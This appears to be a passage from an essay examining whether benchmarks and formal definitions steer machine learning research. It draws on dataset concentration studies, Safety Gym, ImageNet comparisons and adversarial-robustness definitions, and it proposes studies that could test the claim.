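Koch and colleagues multiplied the Gini coefficient by $n/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of datasets, to correct for small samples. A value of 0 means the community uses all its datasets equally, and 1 means it uses only one. A community that uses five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times scores 0.60, which was the median in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

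The communities had alternatives to borrowed datasets. In more than half of them, at least 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for the community's own task. Yet in more than half, at least 57.8% of the papers used datasets borrowed from other tasks. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset developed for image generation. So a more suitable test can exist without becoming the standard, as happened with the hidden safety scores that Leike and colleagues published two years before Safety Gym.

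Researchers at twelve institutions created the datasets behind more than half of all uses. Koch and colleagues point out that these institutions could shape the field's agenda through their datasets, but did not test whether this happens.

Language processing was an exception. Its communities mostly used their own datasets, and concentration rose more slowly there, if at all. Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to collect and label. If so, some of the concentration elsewhere reflects the difficulty of building an alternative, and researchers may be using a dataset they know to be imperfect because they lack the resources to build a better one.

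### Whether a different test would have a different winner

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked 55 models using only four of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Across the 70 possible choices of four tasks, six different models came first. The same 70 choices produced almost 60 different rankings of the top three or top five models.

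The same paper found similar disagreement in reinforcement learning. It compared seven algorithms that learn from recorded play of 46 Atari games, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. On average, the ranking on a single game had a correlation of 0.49 with the overall ranking, so roughly one pair of algorithms in four was in the opposite order. On nine simulated control tasks, the average was 0.54.

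Dehghani and colleagues argue that the choice of benchmark tasks can also influence which models researchers develop. In GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, seven of the eight tasks involve comparing two or more pieces of text. This favours models that can relate the pieces to each other directly, as Transformers do. Every widely cited paper they checked on improving pretrained language models had used GLUE. They suggest that other, equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged other designs. But their measurements show only that rankings change, and nobody knows what researchers would have built with a different benchmark.

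The ImageNet contest provides evidence on the other side. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. They took important architectures developed for ImageNet and trained them from scratch on the new data, and the architectures ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) discusses an earlier test in which other researchers collected new images using ImageNet's original procedure. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same.

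The two sets of results are compatible. Many of the models in the SuperGLUE comparison were variants of one design, so small differences between tasks could change their ranking. The ImageNet architectures span years in which the contest's best error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. The choice of dataset probably matters more when comparing similar models than when measuring large advances.

But ImageNot is a limited test of whether formalisms steer research. Salaudeen and Hardt could test only architectures that exist, and these exist partly because they did well on ImageNet. The comparison leaves out any approach that researchers abandoned early because of a poor ImageNet score. The two datasets also share a formalism, so the result is weak evidence about what a different definition of success would have produced.

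### What a score can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to judge how broadly a benchmark result generalizes. A score on a large random sample supports a claim about similar data. To extend that claim to other datasets, researchers need evidence that the result holds there too. To claim progress on a task in general, they must also show that the benchmark captures the essential parts of that task.

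ImageNet meets the last requirement only partly. It gives each image one label, although about 20% of the images have several plausible ones. To compensate, an answer counts as correct if the label is among the model's five guesses. A model's answer for a picture of a miniature schnauzer is therefore correct even if its guesses are "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a better guide to which model is best than to how well any model classifies images.

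Likewise, a low cost in Safety Gym is good evidence that an agent will have a low cost in new layouts of the same objects. To conclude that safe exploration has improved, researchers would also have to argue that the cost measures the harms that matter, even though no accident in the benchmark is permanent.

Regulators increasingly depend on such arguments. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The paper reviews about 100 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks. One concern is that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general ability, so developers can present a more capable model as a safer one. Because the review selected publications that criticise benchmarks, it identifies possible problems without measuring how common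 they are.

Commercial interests can also influence which tests get attention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examines the benchmarks that AI developers highlight. Many of these benchmarks mostly test science and mathematics, though their designers claim they measure knowledge or reasoning in general. The paper argues that the benchmarks serve marketing more than measurement. If so, a narrow test may spread because it makes a product look good, regardless of the formalism behind it.

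### What researchers gained by changing direction

If a new standard steers researchers, those who follow it should benefit. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, looked for such benefits during the rise of deep learning. They took 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022.

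For each year, they compared the text of a researcher's new papers with that of the researcher's earlier ones to get a persistence score from 0 to 100. They measured impact by a paper's citation rank among all papers from the same conference and year. Their model compares each researcher with themselves over time and controls for changes that affect everyone in a given year and for the number and standing of co-authors.

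Before 2013, persistence had no clear relation to impact. Afterwards, a researcher who scored 10 points higher on persistence ranked about 2 percentile points lower in citations, but published about 0.3 more papers a year at the two conferences. Previously successful researchers and those in established teams were slower to change.

These results support one part of the steering claim, since the field began to reward researchers who changed direction. But the effect is small, and the model accounts for only about 3% of the variation in impact. Researchers also choose how far to persist, so those who changed direction may have differed in other ways. Bao and colleagues do report that several alternative analyses gave the same result.

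More seriously, the persistence score doesn't distinguish a change of method from a change of problem. A researcher who starts applying deep learning to an old problem counts as having changed direction. The claim that formalisms steer research needs evidence that researchers dropped problems, but the score would be much the same if they had only changed their tools.

### A second safety case: small changes to images

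Research on the robustness of image classifiers is a closer parallel to safe exploration. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the change. A neural network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

Researchers turned this observation into a precise problem. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label, and $\ell$ the size of the error. An attacker may add a change $\delta$, but no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In the version that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) popularised in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the designer looks for the classifier with the smallest worst-case error:

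$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Designers commonly set $\varepsilon$ to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for small colour images. To train such a classifier, they repeatedly search for the most damaging permitted change to each image and then train it to classify the changed image correctly.

The definition is convenient because a computer can check it, so nobody has to look at the altered image and decide whether it still shows a panda. But this convenience depends on assuming that real attackers make small changes and that small changes never alter what an image shows.

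Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned the first in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for real attackers who would have to keep their changes imperceptible and found no convincing example. An attacker can cover a stop sign or knock it over to make a self-driving car miss it, or wear a mask to evade a face recognition camera. Someone uploading a banned video must keep it watchable, but can crop it or change its colours far beyond any small limit. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that most papers on defences studied abstract games that did not correspond to a specific security problem.

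*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested the second assumption. It studied the opposite failure, in which a change alters what an image shows but the classifier keeps its old answer. The researchers changed images of handwritten digits, within the permitted limit, so that people saw a different digit. Classifiers trained to resist small changes often kept the original label, and the training made them worse at this test than ordinary classifiers. Even a classifier proven robust failed, because the proof guaranteed that its answer would stay the same when it should have changed.

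An extreme case shows why the two goals conflict. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a change within this limit can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier that never changes its answer within the limit must therefore give every image the same label as the grey one. With smaller limits, the conflict affects only some images, such as a 4 that becomes a 9 when a faint stroke closes its top.

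This fully counts as an omitted failure mode because the formal objective rewards the classifier for it. It is stronger evidence than the lack of permanent accidents in Safety Gym, because Safety Gym's designers could have added them without changing the formalism. Here, the gap comes from the definition itself, which assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the permitted range.

But the neglect was partial and brief. Goodfellow, who had helped start the field, was one of Gilmer's co-authors. Other researchers built tests for different kinds of robustness, including ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and simulated weather to images. The standard definition attracted a lot of work, but researchers still noticed and measured what it left out.

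In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Tramèr and colleagues called small perturbations a "toy" problem and said that progress on it had been slow even after a decade of work. They did not think it had helped that researchers moved on to attacks on language models, where problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress.

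### Rival explanations

Several other processes could leave a field with one dominant formalism and some neglected failures. They make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The formalism was better | Methods built for it also do well on tests that its supporters did not design |
| Code and simulators already existed | Topics follow the available software, even if the formalism stays the same |
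| Funders and laboratories moved on | Work declines on all problems in the area, starting when the money moves |
| The omitted problems were harder | People who try them make slow progress under any formalism |
| The formalism steered research | Gaps appear where the formalism has no variable for a harm, even if the harm is easy to study |

The first explanation, superiority, has strong support in the case of deep learning. AlphaFold, a deep learning system, far outperformed all earlier methods in a contest for predicting the shapes of proteins, which structural biologists had run since 1994, long before deep learning became popular. The ranking on ImageNot also supports this explanation. Superiority explains less in the safety cases. Optimal controllers failed when engineers examined how much model error they could tolerate, and robust classifiers failed when people relabelled the images.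 The formalisms had real merits, but success on their own measures was a poor guide to the failures they omitted.

The second explanation fits safe reinforcement learning well, since the standard software libraries mostly limit total cost. But software is a rival explanation only if it was written for reasons unrelated to the formalism. The physics simulator behind Safety Gym was, and it would have favoured robot tasks under any formalism. Safety Gym's own code was written to support constrained MDPs, so its influence is part of the formalism's influence. Availability alone also doesn't lead to wide use, as the little-used datasets in Koch and colleagues' data show.

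Money certainly influenced the larger field. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. A change in funding can explain why researchers moved from robots to language models, but not why some of them kept using the constrained MDP, with its limit on average cost. A better explanation is that they already knew the algorithms for it.

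The fourth explanation, difficulty, fits some cases but not others. It probably explains much of the neglect of irreversible harm, because an agent needs a good model to predict whether it can return. It does not explain the neglect of stability margins in control theory, where a student worked out much of the basis for the missing theory in a master's thesis. Nor does it explain why image classifier researchers kept working for a decade on a problem they could not solve, though they could easily measure progress on it.

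The timing in safe exploration also counts against a strong version of the steering claim. Some researchers were using constraints before 2019, so Safety Gym may only have sped up a change already under way. The later shift towards finished policies also occurred outside the standard formalism.

### What a shared formalism makes possible

Any harm from steering has to be weighed against how much fields achieve without a common standard. Koch and Peterson describe AI research before the late 1980s as split into rival schools that could not agree on what intelligence was or how to recognise progress. Researchers demonstrated their ideas on toy problems and promised that the same ideas would work on harder ones, but they rarely did. When the promises failed, funding collapsed. DARPA's benchmarks gave the schools a way to compare results even though they still disagreed about theory.

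Shared benchmarks also help outsiders. Koch and colleagues note that a shared dataset spares smaller groups the cost of collecting their own, and that a single agreed measure lets people judge a contribution quickly. A benchmark can draw attention to a neglected approach. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning suffered from a stigma until it produced striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood.

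A common problem also lets researchers build on the best existing method instead of repeating earlier work. Statisticians had warned against reusing the same test data, because methods would gradually adapt to it, but machine learning researchers put their test data online anyway. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because by the standards of statistics they should not have worked.

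When many teams work on the same problem, their failures can also be informative. In 2017 sociologists organised the Fragile Families Challenge, in which teams submitted 160 models that used survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship. So many poor results on the same data are stronger evidence that such outcomes are hard to predict than one poor result would be, because it is less likely that the teams all chose the wrong method. Freiesleben and Zezulka note, however, that missing information or too small a sample could still explain the results.

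Finally, a precise definition lets critics prove a claim wrong, as Doyle did with LQG control. In robustness research, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them seemed to work mainly because they hid the information that attackers used to search for damaging changes to an input. Athalye and colleagues used better search methods to break six of these completely and one partly. Each defence was claimed to resist all changes up to a stated limit, so one successful attack within that limit was enough to refute the claim, whereas a claim of general robustness would have been much harder to test.

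A field can get these benefits with more than one formalism. Several precise definitions would allow the same kind of refutation, and researchers could compare results within each. But every additional definition divides the available researchers further and makes it harder to compare methods across the field.

### Studies that could settle more

The most direct way to test the steering claim in safe exploration would be to compare research before and after November 2019 with research in a similar subfield that did not adopt a standard benchmark. Readers who do not know the hypothesis could record which harms each paper measures, such as whether any damage lasts beyond an episode. If $Y$ is the share of papers that measure lasting damage, $S$ stands for safe exploration and $M$ for the matched subfield, the estimated effect is

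$$\hat\tau=\big(Y_{S,\text{after}}-Y_{S,\text{before}}\big)-\big(Y_{M,\text{after}}-Y_{M,\text{before}}\big).$$

Suppose the share falls from 20% to 8% in safe exploration and from 18% to 14% in the matched subfield. The estimated effect of the benchmark is then a fall of 8 percentage points. This estimate assumes that, without the benchmark, the share would have changed by the same amount in both subfields. Researchers could partly check this by comparing the subfields' trends over several years before 2019.

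A good field to compare with safe exploration would be hard to find. Research on side effects is one candidate, but it got its own benchmark, SafeLife, in the same year. It may also have lost researchers to safe exploration or gained some from it, which would distort the comparison. Robot learning on real machines might be a better choice because damage there lasts and no single benchmark dominates, but hardware is expensive and changes for reasons unrelated to the formalism.

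A study of safe exploration alone would also have too few papers to detect anything but a very large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in this example, researchers would need about 600 papers in each of the four groups, but Wachi and colleagues' survey lists only 40 methods for agents that learn by interacting with an environment. Pooling many benchmarks from different subfields would give a more precise average, but that average would be less informative about any one subfield.

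Gaps in software support could help separate the effect of code from the effect of the formalism. Support for the interface that Safety Gym depended on ended after 2021, and Safety-Gymnasium appeared in 2023. The gap made one set of tasks harder to use but did not change the mathematics. If software was the main influence, experiments with those tasks should have declined during the gap, while theoretical work on constrained MDPs continued as before. Bullet-Safety-Gym was available as a substitute from 2022, so any decline may have been small.

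Organisers of a research competition could run a true experiment by giving all teams the same simulated robots and starting code, then assigning the scoring rule at random. Half the teams would compete on reward and average cost, and the other half on a score that also counts permanent losses. Independent testers would then check every agent for both kinds of harm, and for harms that neither score includes. The contest would show how a scoring rule affects a few months of work, but not how it affects careers or the questions students learn to ask.

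Peer review is easier to study directly. Dehghani and colleagues say that reviewers often criticise papers for leaving out a standard dataset. An experimenter could send reviewers two versions of a manuscript, one with results on a familiar benchmark and the other with equally strong results for the same method on a less familiar test. If reviewers consistently preferred the familiar version, that would be direct evidence for one way a standard is supposed to steer research.
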